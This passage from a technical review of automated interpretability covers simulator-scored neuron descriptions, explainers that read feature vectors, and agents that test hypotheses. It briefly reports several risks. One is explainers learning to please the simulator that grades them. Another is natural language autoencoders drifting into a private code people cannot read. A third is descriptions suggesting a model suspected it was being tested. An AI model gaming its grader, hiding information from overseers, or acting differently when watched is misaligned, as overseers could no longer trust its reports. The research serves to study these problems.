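The first simulator was trained on 2,000 random neurons, plus 109 neurons with a candidate description that mentions one of Llama's special tokens. With two ends per neuron and 25 excerpts per end, this gave 105,450 training items. Each item's description was drawn at random from the neuron's candidates, so many of the descriptions must have been wrong. If an item pairs "official documentation" with a neuron that responds to "ab", the simulator has to predict activity that the description gives it no reason to expect. Training on such items teaches it to rely less on the description than it should. Still, enough of the descriptions were right for the first simulator to tell good candidates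 from bad ones.

The researchers then took another 2,000 neurons, ranked the candidates with the first simulator and kept only the best description for each end. They trained the second simulator on these, with five excerpts per description (about 20,000 items), and used it for all later scoring. The report does not compare the two simulators, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Some neurons respond to special tokens, which are markers in the chat format, such as the one that opens a text. The simulator could not at first score descriptions that mentioned these tokens, because it has the same tokenizer as the subject model. The group added four substitute tokens to the vocabulary and used them to replace the markers in the simulator's input.

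### From a closed explainer to an open one

Sampling many candidates for every neuron takes a lot of compute, so the next step was to train an explainer that needs fewer attempts. Distillation means training a model on another model's output, or on selected output of its own. The explainer was distilled in three stages.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each end of 2,000 random neurons, and the simulator picked the best of each 50. The group then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce the winning description directly when given 10 to 20 exemplars, without a solved example in the prompt. No larger model was involved. GPT-4o-mini had written all the descriptions it was trained on, so the only new information was the simulator's choice among them.

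The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini then wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each end of every neuron's activation range in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Transluce released a database of the best description from each set of 25.

Finally, the group produced the open explainer by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same way on the database descriptions of 8,000 random neurons. The explainer started from the same weights as the network it describes, but it has no access to that network's internals and reads highlighted text like any other explainer.

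| Model | Its job | Its training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Wrote the first 50 candidates per neuron end | No extra training |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (closed) | Wrote the released database, as best of 25 | Best-of-50 descriptions for 2,000 neurons |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as explainer (open) | Released for others to use | Best-of-25 descriptions for 8,000 neurons |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as simulator (open) | Scored the candidates | Real activations, paired with descriptions |

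The descriptions in the database therefore come from a closed model, even though Transluce also has an open one that scored slightly higher. Choi and colleagues say they used the closed model because it was faster. The open model's speed depended on how many GPUs they had, while the closed model's depended only on how fast they could send requests to OpenAI.

The student could do better than its teacher because it learned only from the best of each 25 descriptions the teacher wrote, and it had four times as many neurons to learn from. However, the same simulator picked the training data and graded the result, so part of the gain could come from learning to write descriptions that this simulator scores highly.

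### What more candidates buy

For L31/N8883, sampling more candidates and keeping the best one raises the expected score, but each extra candidate adds less than the one before. A single candidate drawn at random from the five has an average score of 0.25. The best of two averages 0.45, the best of three 0.61, and the best of four 0.74. The best of all five scores 0.86.

Choi and colleagues measured this over both ends of 2,000 random neurons, with GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning. The average score of the best of k candidates followed a power law with a ceiling. Such a curve can be written as

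s(k) = s∞ − c × k^(−a),

where s∞ is the ceiling and c and a are positive constants. Each doubling of k reduces the remaining distance to the ceiling by the same factor. If a were 0.5, for instance, four times as many candidates would halve the distance. The group fitted the curve to values of k up to 25, and it correctly predicted the average scores from 26 to 50. Anyone who plans a run of this kind can therefore measure a small sample and work out in advance whether more candidates are worth the price.

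Distillation raised scores at every number of candidates. With 50 candidates, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini reached a score that would have taken the original model about 150. Its fitted ceiling was also higher, so if the curves hold, the original model could not match the fine-tuned model's best scores with any number of candidates. The open Llama explainer had a higher ceiling still, but this second gain was much smaller than the first. The comparison used no neurons from the explainers' training data.

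Scores also vary with depth. For all three explainers, the average falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises, so the cause is probably in the neurons or the simulator. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, the scores form two clusters, one for neurons with good descriptions and one for neurons with poor ones. In most layers the most common scores are around 0.5 or higher, whereas those of Bills and colleagues were mostly near zero. The two projects used different subject models, texts and simulators, so this difference does not measure progress in writing descriptions.

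### Changes to the prompt that lowered scores

The group tested several choices with GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning. Replacing the highlighted text with the old list of tokens and activations gave lower scores. Their simulator was trained on descriptions written from highlighted text, which might have biased the scores towards that format. They therefore repeated the test on 100 neurons with an ordinary prompted simulator, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the old format still scored lower.

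In a test on 1,000 random neurons, descriptions also scored lower when the prompt contained several solved examples instead of one, regardless of the number of candidate descriptions (k). Choi and colleagues suspect that extra examples make the candidates more alike, but note that this cannot explain the result at k = 1, where there is only one candidate. Another possible reason is that the puzzles are tidier than real neurons and encourage tidy answers, but the experiment can't show whether this is true.

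Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, also lowered the scores. The group again attributes this to reduced diversity. They had written only two solved examples with reasoning, compared with 19 puzzles for the normal prompt, so the smaller pool may explain part of the drop. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, and the result may well not hold for newer models trained specifically to reason.

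If diversity is the right explanation, the best prompt for generating a single description may not be the best for generating 25 to choose from. For choosing among 25, a prompt that produces one excellent description and 24 poor ones is better than a prompt that produces 25 decent ones, provided that the excellent description gets the highest simulator score.

### Where the money went

For the whole database, GPT-4o-mini processed 50.8 billion input tokens and produced 595 million output tokens, which cost $15,951. Scoring took 2,891 GPU-hours on eight machines with eight A100 processors each, and cost $5,174. The total was $21,125, or about $0.046 per neuron and $0.023 for each end.

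The group used an average of about 2,200 input tokens and 26 output tokens for each of the 22.9 million candidates. Prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens reproduce the OpenAI bill to the cent, and at those prices more than 95% of the bill was for input. Most of that input spending went toward making the candidates diverse, because the model would have needed to read the exemplars only once if all 25 candidates had come from one prompt.

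These figures cover only the final run. They exclude the computing time for finding the exemplars in billions of tokens of text and for fine-tuning the simulator and the explainers. The first round of 50 candidates had only 200,000 descriptions, less than 1% of the number in the final run.

### Does the selection pick better descriptions?

The pipeline depends on the simulator to choose the training data, select descriptions for the database, and provide the scores used to compare explainers. Choi and colleagues point out the main risk, which is that during fine-tuning a simulator can learn connections between descriptions and activations that no human reader would make, and then give higher scores to descriptions that people find less clear. They proposed asking people to predict activations from descriptions and training the simulator on those predictions, but had not done so.

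The choice of simulator affects the score. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 with the fine-tuned simulator and 0.38 with the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The group expected a gap, because a model gets better at simulating with practice. But the scores alone don't separate the effect of skill from that of private code. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of the field, raises the same objection to simulation in general, arguing that a high score may reflect the simulator's own ability to match patterns more than the quality of the description.

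*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from outside the pipeline, testing Transluce's descriptions for 2,560 neurons without a simulator. For each description, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. A description passed if the neuron's peak activation was higher on average for the first five. Transluce's descriptions passed 89.8% of the time, compared with 85.6% for single descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the top five excerpts in Transluce's data.

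The improvement removes more than a quarter of the failures and is probably real, since the margin of error on each figure is a little over one percentage point. The simulator's preferences are evidently related to how neurons behave. But the test is easy, because a description unrelated to the neuron would pass about half the time. It also cannot isolate the effect of selection, since the two sets of descriptions also differ in the number of exemplars and in the explainer's fine-tuning.

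Another risk is overfitting. With enough candidates, one will match the 25 validation excerpts by luck and do worse on new text. Choi and colleagues checked this for 100 neurons and found that the best of 25 candidates scored only 0.04 lower on the test excerpts than on the validation excerpts, and that the two sets of scores were strongly correlated. This drop matters little for the database but more for the scaling results, which all use validation scores. A lucky match is more likely at k = 50 than at k = 5, so the true curve may flatten sooner than the published one. The group avoided the test set because of the compute required, which they estimated at 116 GPU-hours to score the best description of every neuron. At the price they paid for scoring, that would have cost roughly $200.

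### Who has used the models since

Transluce released the code as *observatory* (2024) and put the explainer and simulator online at the end of October 2024. The licence on the code and on Transluce's *llama_8b_explainer* lets anyone use and change them. The explainer's page has no description, and the model has had few downloads. One count showed 124 in a month, and another, on Transluce's list of models, showed 12.

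*ADAG*, which comes partly from Transluce, makes the most substantial reuse of both models. Instead of activations, the explainer received input attributions, which measure how much each earlier token contributed to a group of neurons. It had never been trained on attributions, but they came in the same format, as text with some tokens highlighted. For eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand from the Dallas circuit, the best of 20 descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.774. Increasing the number of candidates from five to 20 again gave a substantial gain. Requiring at least one highlighted item worked best, whereas the original pipeline required at least three.

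The wording was less impressive. For one group concerned with Iowa, the description that the simulator scored highest begins "mentions of cities or cities" and goes on to connect "Rapids" with New York. A human reader would learn little about Cedar Rapids from it. This output illustrates the risk that Choi and colleagues described, although short questions about state capitals are far from the varied text on which both models trained. The models are also awkward to use elsewhere, and *ADAG* applies them only to subject models with the Llama 3 tokenizer.

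In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the same method to train a new simulator for SAE features, with feature labels from Neuronpedia and texts from FineWeb. Several of them work at Transluce, so this is not an independent replication. According to Transluce's page for the new simulator, running it requires the lab's own code as well as the standard software library. No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the whole process, from the first 50 candidates to the open explainer.

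Outsiders have found the database easier to adopt than the models. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses the database's descriptions to classify the neurons that are active when the model answers moral questions. The study did not verify individual descriptions on its own prompts, and it avoids claiming that a neuron with a moral-sounding label performs moral reasoning. It also uses a Transluce tool that shortens the descriptions with GPT-4o-mini, groups similar ones and gives each group a title. The simulator has scored the original descriptions, but nobody has tested the titles against any neuron's activations.

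## Can a model describe a feature from its vector alone?

Every explainer so far has read texts on which a component was active. To collect those texts, researchers have to run the subject model over a large corpus, and repeat this for each new dictionary of features. They can avoid this step by using the feature's vector alone. Every SAE feature has a decoder direction, a vector in the same space as the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Researchers can insert this vector into a language model's activations at the position of a word and ask the model what the word means.

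A model might be able to describe a feature from its vector alone, because its later layers already turn residual-stream vectors into text. If Llama represents rivers with a certain direction, adding that direction to its activations might make it write about rivers even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

### Inserting a vector without training

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, had LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, an older chat model from Meta, describe its own activation vectors without training it for the task. They ran the model on an ordinary text and copied the activation vector at one layer and token. They then gave it a new prompt in which the user's message was five placeholder tokens and the reply began "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". As the model processed this prompt, they replaced the placeholders' activations at an early layer with the copied vector. The model then completed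 the reply by summarizing a message whose only content was that vector.

Part of such a summary may have little to do with the vector, because a language model that has written "Mount Everest" can easily go on to write "is a popular tourist attraction" by itself. The researchers therefore gave each word of the output a relevancy score,

P(word | prompt, earlier output, vector) − P(word | prompt, earlier output, no vector).

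If the score is high for "Everest" and near zero for "attraction", the vector made the model write "Everest" but had little effect on its writing "attraction". The score doesn't measure whether "Everest" is a correct reading of the vector.

To test correctness, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games in which the state of every object is known. They gave the model the vector from the last mention of an object and had it choose between a true and a false state for that object. The model was right in about 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the layer. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, does about as well when trained on 100 labelled examples. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the vector evidently carried some information the model could read, but choosing between two options is much easier than writing a description from scratch.

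Ghandeharioun and colleagues published a closely related method, Patchscopes, in the same year. According to Chen and colleagues, Patchscopes also decodes a vector by patching it into a model's forward pass, and can transform the vector before patching it in.

Untrained insertion is sensitive to the length of the vector. A decoder direction can be much shorter than the activations around it, in which case it has little effect on the later layers. If a researcher scales it up too far, it may overwhelm the prompt's effect. When Li and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline, they inserted each vector v at five scales (v, 5v, 10v, 25v and 50v) and counted only the best of the five descriptions. They call the result an upper bound, and it was still poor for SAE features.

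### Training a model to read its own vectors

Li and colleagues then trained the explainer to do the task. Their subject model was Llama-3.1-8B, and their main explainer started as a copy of it. The prompt was a question such as "What does v mean at layer 12?", with the feature's decoder direction in the place of v, inserted where the model would normally look up the vector for a word. The correct answer was the feature's label on Neuronpedia. The training loss is

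L = −average of log p(label | Πv, layer),

taken over all the training features. It falls as the explainer assigns a higher probability to the words of the correct label.

Π is a learned projection, needed only if the explainer is a different model from the subject. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has activations of 8,192 numbers, so Π has to convert the smaller model's vector of 4,096 numbers to that length. The researchers used a separate projection for each layer of the subject model and trained them together with the explainer.

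They held out 50 features per layer for testing, 1,550 in all. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each new description matched the Neuronpedia label. They also computed simulation scores for the SAE features and for two kinds of vector that the explainer had not seen in training. One was the full activation at a token, and the other was the difference between the activations on two parallel sentences, such as one about Paris and one about Rome. For these two kinds, the simulator had to predict how strongly the activations on other texts point in the vector's direction. All scores are multiplied by 100.

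| Explainer | Features, judge | Features, simulation | Full activations, simulation | Differences, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject model) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
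| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the training feature with the most similar direction and copies its label. It scored 58.5 with the judge, so a good part of the task can be done by looking up similar vectors. The trained copy of Llama scored 76.2. It also did much better on full activations, which a model that had only memorised the training features would probably handle badly. It reached 71% of its final judge score when trained on about 1,000 features per layer, less than 1% of the training data. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, reached 35% of its own final score with the same amount of data.

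### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

Li and colleagues use these results to argue that a model trained to explain its own internal computations can explain them more accurately than other models with the same training, which they call the privileged access hypothesis. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B beat Qwen and, more surprisingly, a 70-billion-parameter Llama from the same family.

The result for the 70B model depends heavily on how the projection Π is initialized. The group first initialized Π randomly, so the large model had to learn a new coordinate system and the task at the same time. They then tried pre-training Π by running both models on the same web text and adjusting Π until the small model's projected activations were as close as possible to the large model's activations at the same positions. This raised the 70B explainer's score with the judge from 63.9 to 74.1. Its simulation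 score on SAE features was 45.2, level with the 45.1 of the model that was explaining itself. For SAE features, then, most of the apparent advantage of self-explanation came from not having to translate between two models' activations.

On full activations, the 70B model improved from 12.6 to 33.8 but stayed far behind the smaller model's 49.7, and even behind SelfIE, which had no training. Supporters of the hypothesis can reasonably cite this gap, but the translation was still rough. On a measure of whether the subject model's features activate at the same positions in both models, the 70B model with its pre-trained projection reached 54%, compared with 94% for Llama-3-8B. It is unclear whether a better map would close more of the gap.

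Llama-3-8B, a different model, described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did, which counts against a strict reading of the hypothesis. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the subject, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 with the judge, compared with 43.5 for Gemma-2-9B itself and 34.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with Qwen is less informative because Qwen started from a random projection, and the group reports no pre-trained one for it. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity of activations predicts how good an explainer will be, and their results support this well. But this also means that any close relative of the subject model has the "access", and any model with a good enough map has some of it.

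Two further tasks test whether a model can predict the result of an experiment on itself. In one, the subject model completed a sentence like "Paris is the capital of" from a list of options, while the researchers patched in some activations from a sentence about Rome. The explainer saw the sentence, the position and the inserted vector, and had to predict whether the answer would change and to what. In the other, the subject model answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the subject model would have answered without the hint.

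With Qwen3-8B as the subject, a trained copy of Qwen was exactly right on 64.0% of the patching questions and 83.4% of the hint questions. A trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1% and 58.1%, and Qwen without this training scored only 5.0% and 8.9%. When Llama was the subject, Llama was the better explainer on both tasks.

When the group retrained the Qwen explainer for the patching task without the vector in the prompt, it still got 59.9% right, which is higher than Llama's score with the vector. The hint task never included a vector. A copy of Qwen can probably do much of this by working out what it would answer itself, which is useful for predicting Qwen but doesn't require reading Qwen's internal states.

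### Carrying vectors between models

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained explainers of this kind for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and approached the translation problem more directly. They also dealt with the problem of vector length. At a chosen layer, they add the decoder direction v to the activation h of each of the last four tokens of the prompt:

h′ = h + α × n × v/‖v‖.

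Norm-matched injection divides v by its length ‖v‖, which makes all decoder directions equally long, and then multiplies the result by α and by n, the average length of the four activations. If n is 500 and α is 0.2, the added vector has length 100, whatever the length of v.

Fine-tuning changes only the layers after the injection. The earlier layers never process the injected vector, and freezing them keeps the activation space at the injection layer the same as when the SAE was trained. Each training example pairs a decoder direction with a Neuronpedia label, and the prompt is always the same apart from the vector.

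The researchers measured reference agreement, the share of features for which a judge model finds that the new description agrees with the Neuronpedia label. Their strictest large test set has 1,000 features whose labels all passed a demanding quality filter. On this set, with the vector's scale α set to 0.2, the 27-billion-parameter model's reference agreement was 1.2% before fine-tuning, 41.3% after training on only 1,500 pairs, and 56.1% after 48,000 pairs. The researchers also trained separate explainers with other values of α and tested each at its training value. Agreement stayed between 53.4% and 56.1% for values from 0.1 to 1, but fell to 16.2% at 0.01.

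The 56.1% agreement was the best result, from layer 16 of the 27B model. With the same number of training pairs, layer 22 of the 1B model reached 6.7%. Agreement generally rose with model size and fell in later layers. Later layers may do worse because the model has fewer layers left to turn the inserted vector into words. But each combination of model and layer has its own SAE, and some SAEs may have features that are harder to describe.

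To describe features of another model, Meng and colleagues trained an adapter. It's a single linear map, Wx + b, fitted on ordinary web text so that it turns the other model's activation at each token into the 27B model's activation at the same token. For a decoder direction only W is needed, because a feature's contribution is the difference that it makes:

[W(h + v) + b] − [Wh + b] = Wv.

The adapter needs token-by-token pairs of activations, but no labels for the new model's features. The pairs were easy to get here because all three Gemma models split text into the same tokens.

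They compared this arrangement with explainers trained directly on the smaller models. For features of the 1B model, descriptions from the 27B explainer with an adapter agreed with the labels 17.4% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the 1B model explained its own features. For the 4B model, self-explanation did better, at 39.4% against 32.1% for the adapter. The 1B difference is small enough to be noise, especially as the group ran each configuration only once, but the 4B difference is not. Together with the results for the 70B Llama, these findings suggest that a larger model can make up for an imperfect translation when the smaller model describes features poorly, but that an explainer benefits greatly from working in the feature's own coordinates.

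The explainer works without an adapter on a different SAE for the same layer of the same model, since both dictionaries use the same activation space. The 27B explainer, trained on a dictionary of 262,000 features, reached 65.9% agreement on a dictionary of 65,000 features that was not used in its training. This is probably the best practical argument for the approach, because a lab that often retrains its SAEs could train the explainer once and describe each new dictionary without searching for exemplars again.

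The explainer can also describe combinations of directions. When the researchers injected directions for river names and overflowing together, it wrote "river overflow". For enthusiasm and coffee, it wrote "love of coffee". These are selected examples, but a lookup table of labels could not have produced them.

### Learning from faulty labels

Li and colleagues and Meng and colleagues both trained on Neuronpedia labels, which a language model had written from exemplars. Many of these labels are bad. Before training, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model by hand. For 155 of them, the top texts had no coherent pattern to describe. Of the other 45, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label and 22 had an inaccurate one. Meng and colleagues therefore trained only on feature-label pairs that passed a filter by another language model.

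A trained explainer can be more accurate than the labels it learned from if the errors in those labels are unsystematic. Suppose a hundred features with similar directions all respond to contrasts, and thirty have wrong labels, each wrong in its own way. The explainer can't predict the individual mistakes from the vectors, so its best guess for a new vector in that region is still "contrasts". Something similar seems to have happened in Li and colleagues' work. One of their features activates on phrases like "rather than". Its label describes technical terms about computational processes, while the trained explainer wrote "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". On average, the explainer's descriptions had slightly higher simulation scores than its training labels, 45.1 compared with 43.3.

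The group also examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed about 44 of the zeros to the label, 11 to the judge, 27 to genuine errors by the explainer, and 18 to features so rarely active that they are hard to describe. The descriptions of these rarely active features are still wrong, so the explainer was at fault in nearly half of the 100 cases.

The student also learns errors that follow a pattern. If seventy of the hundred labels were "technical terms", because the exemplars came mostly from technical documents, the student would learn to write "technical terms". It would also learn to leave out whatever the labelling method consistently omits. Labels written from the strongest activations omit what a feature does at weaker ones, and labels about inputs omit effects on the output. A student that has never seen a label with this information isn't taught to supply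 it, even if the vector contains it.

Reference agreement can't separate the two cases, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish correctness. Their examples of disagreement are encouraging, though. One feature activates most strongly on the word "forever" in all kinds of contexts. Its label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the explainer wrote "forever". Another activates most strongly on "lively", whether the text is about a debate or a piece of music. Its label mentions energetic social activities, while the explainer wrote "lively atmosphere", which is closer but still too narrow.

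The filter also restricts the agreement figures to features with a coherent pattern and a plausible label. A trained explainer will produce a confident phrase for any vector, including those of the many features without a pattern. A reader could not tell from the phrase that the pattern is missing, but would at least notice its absence by looking at the exemplars.

### Using measured activations as the reward

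If labels are the weak point, researchers can train the explainer on something else. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from Neuronpedia labels, then uses the subject model's activations to decide which descriptions are better. The explainer is the instruction-tuned version of the subject model. The injection method is much like SAEVerbalizer's, with the vector scaled to the full length of the activation it joins.

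The first stage of training uses 10,000 to 40,000 labelled features, depending on the model and layer. The researchers then take several thousand new features, and the explainer writes six candidate descriptions of each. Another language model writes four short texts to match each candidate, and the subject model processes them. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of the four texts.

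The group turns the scores into preference pairs. The candidate with the highest score is the winner, and the loser is the best candidate whose score is at least 15% lower. If the six scores are 40, 38, 33, 20, 5 and 0, the description that scored 40 wins and the one that scored 33 loses. The description that scored 38 is too close to the winner for the difference to mean much, and the one that scored 0 would be too easy to reject. The group drops a feature if no candidate gets a reasonable activation or if all candidates score about the same.

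They train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one output to another. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]),

where p is the probability that the explainer now gives to a description, p₀ is the probability that it gave at the start of the round, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser than it was before. The constant β controls how far the explainer may drift from where it started. After one round, the improved explainer writes new candidates, usually for the same features, and the researchers repeat the process once.

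After the first stage of training, the explainer described one Gemma feature as "HTML tags and their attributes". After one round of DPO, it described the feature as the opening tag of a table footnote, and after two rounds, as the tags that open and close superscript text. Only texts written from the last description activated the feature strongly, and all of them did.

The main evaluation used 300 held-out features. A language model wrote ten sentences from each description of a feature. Generative accuracy is the percentage of these sentences on which the feature reaches at least half of its highest activation on Neuronpedia.

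| Source of the description | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default (GPT-4o-mini) | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

The improvement over the default labels, on which the explainer had trained, is large and statistically significant. Most of it came from the first round of DPO. The lead over labels written by much stronger models, which read exemplars in the usual way, is smaller. On Llama it is about three points over Claude and four over GPT-5, though the GPT-5 labels scored 52.5 instead of 54.5 in a separate significance test, which makes that lead about six points. It's still impressive that an explainer with eight billion parameters and no exemplars can match them. Training also takes little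 compute. On one A100 GPU, each training stage for the smaller models takes about an hour, and each set of preference pairs takes three or four hours to produce.

Like other scores based on texts written to match a description, the reward doesn't penalise descriptions that are too narrow. One Llama feature was given a description about film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with three such titles activated it four times as strongly as any text recorded on Neuronpedia. The feature may well respond to "Hates" anywhere, but the reward doesn't encourage the explainer to check this or to remove the films from the description. He and colleagues noticed a related effect when they used ten candidates instead of two. Generative accuracy went up, but the descriptions became worse at matching the feature's effect on the model's output. They suspect that choosing for the highest activation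 narrows the meaning.

Generative accuracy can't show whether a description is too narrow, because it is very nearly the same as the reward. The group used different prompts for the training and test texts, which guards against tricks that depend on one prompt, but not against narrowness. They also compared descriptions of features whose decoder directions are very different. The default labels were suspiciously similar in 15.9% of these pairs, compared with 3.7% for SAEExplainer's descriptions. Either greater precision or excessive narrowness would explain that result. Testing detection on real texts that activate the feature would distinguish the two, because a description that is too narrow would miss many of those texts.

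### Describing one activation on one input

A feature's decoder direction is fixed, so a description of it should hold for every text. Some systems, including SelfIE in its original form, instead describe the subject model's activation at one token of one text. That activation mixes whatever the model is representing at that moment, so a good description might mention the topic, the user's apparent mood and a plan for the next line. Such a description would not work as a label for a component, because the activation will be different at the next token.

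Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about a subject model's activations. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), these models learn from questions whose answers are known from the source text. For example, an oracle may have to answer questions about the subject model's system prompt from the activations alone. Researchers can check these answers directly, but they can train the oracle only on things they already know and have to hope that the skill carries over to things they don't.

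Oracles can also describe SAE features, though it isn't their main purpose. He et al. used them as a baseline. The oracles scored 20.3 in generative accuracy on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 31.2 on layer 15 of Llama, both slightly below the scores of the default Neuronpedia labels.

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, do without known answers. As the introductory page on Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers judge a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. The verbalizer, a copy of the subject model, receives the activation h and writes a few paragraphs. The reconstructor, which consists of the subject model's layers up to the one under study, reads only these paragraphs and outputs a vector ĥ. The measure of success is the fraction of variance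 explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer ĥ comes to h.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle communicate in a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce this risk by first training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the source texts, and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far. Training on the summaries alone gave a fraction of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

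The descriptions contain false details. If a text mentions a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king who does not appear in it. The researchers found that such claims usually fit the theme of the text even when the specifics are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. One would expect the objective to produce this kind of confabulation, because the wrong king from the right dynasty probably leads to a vector close to the right one.

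A high reconstruction score is therefore not enough, so the group also checked important findings in other ways. In one check, they edited a description to see whether the subject model's behaviour changed to match. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and asked it to write the second. The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, changed the carrots and rhyme words to match, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. With enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd.

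The researchers also checked the descriptions by looking for a cause in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

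Some findings can't be checked against independent evidence. The descriptions sometimes indicate that Claude suspects it is being tested when it hasn't written anything of the kind, and there is no record of what it believed. The researchers could only check that these descriptions varied as expected. Such descriptions appeared more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

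## Do agents that run experiments write better descriptions?

One feature of Gemma-2-2B activates most strongly on program code that uses locks, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. An explainer that only reads these texts can't easily tell whether the feature responds to locks in code or just to the word "lock". The sentence "He turned the lock on the door" would help, but if the feature doesn't respond to it, the sentence won't be among those texts, so someone has to write it. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote and tested this sentence. The feature did not respond, so the final description covers locks in code and rules out ordinary ones.

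An agent of this kind is a language model that starts with one or more hypotheses, usually from exemplars, and writes new texts to test them. A program runs the subject model on these texts and returns the activations. The agent then keeps, revises or drops each hypothesis, and repeats the process until a hypothesis has held up in testing or the budget runs out.

A description is too broad if a text fits it but doesn't activate the component. For example, the one-shot description of a feature in Qwen3-4B was English contractions with "n't". SAGE's agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". The description is too narrow if the component activates on a hard negative, which is a text that falls just outside the description. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats every description as a hypothesis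 to test on both hard negatives and new positive examples.

### One run from start to finish

Real neurons come without an answer key. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, therefore built more than 2,000 functions with known rules and had language models work out the rules by experiment. Many of the functions operate on numbers or strings, but 140 of them imitate a neuron that responds to one concept. For these, the researchers instructed Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to judge whether a word is related to the concept. The function's output is

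p₁ / (p₀ + p₁),

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives to the answers "1" (related) and "0" (unrelated). Words that people had listed as related scored 0.85 on average, and words from other concepts scored 0.08.

In one published run, GPT-4 had to identify a function whose concept was road transport. It received no exemplars and tested 25 words in four rounds:

| Round | Words that got a response | Words with an output near zero |
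|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

The first round was a random sample that happened to include a match, "car". After the second round, GPT-4 guessed that the concept was transport, and after the third it narrowed this to ground transport. In the fourth, it tested this guess on vehicles that fly or go underwater. It finally described the function as selective for ground transportation vehicles.

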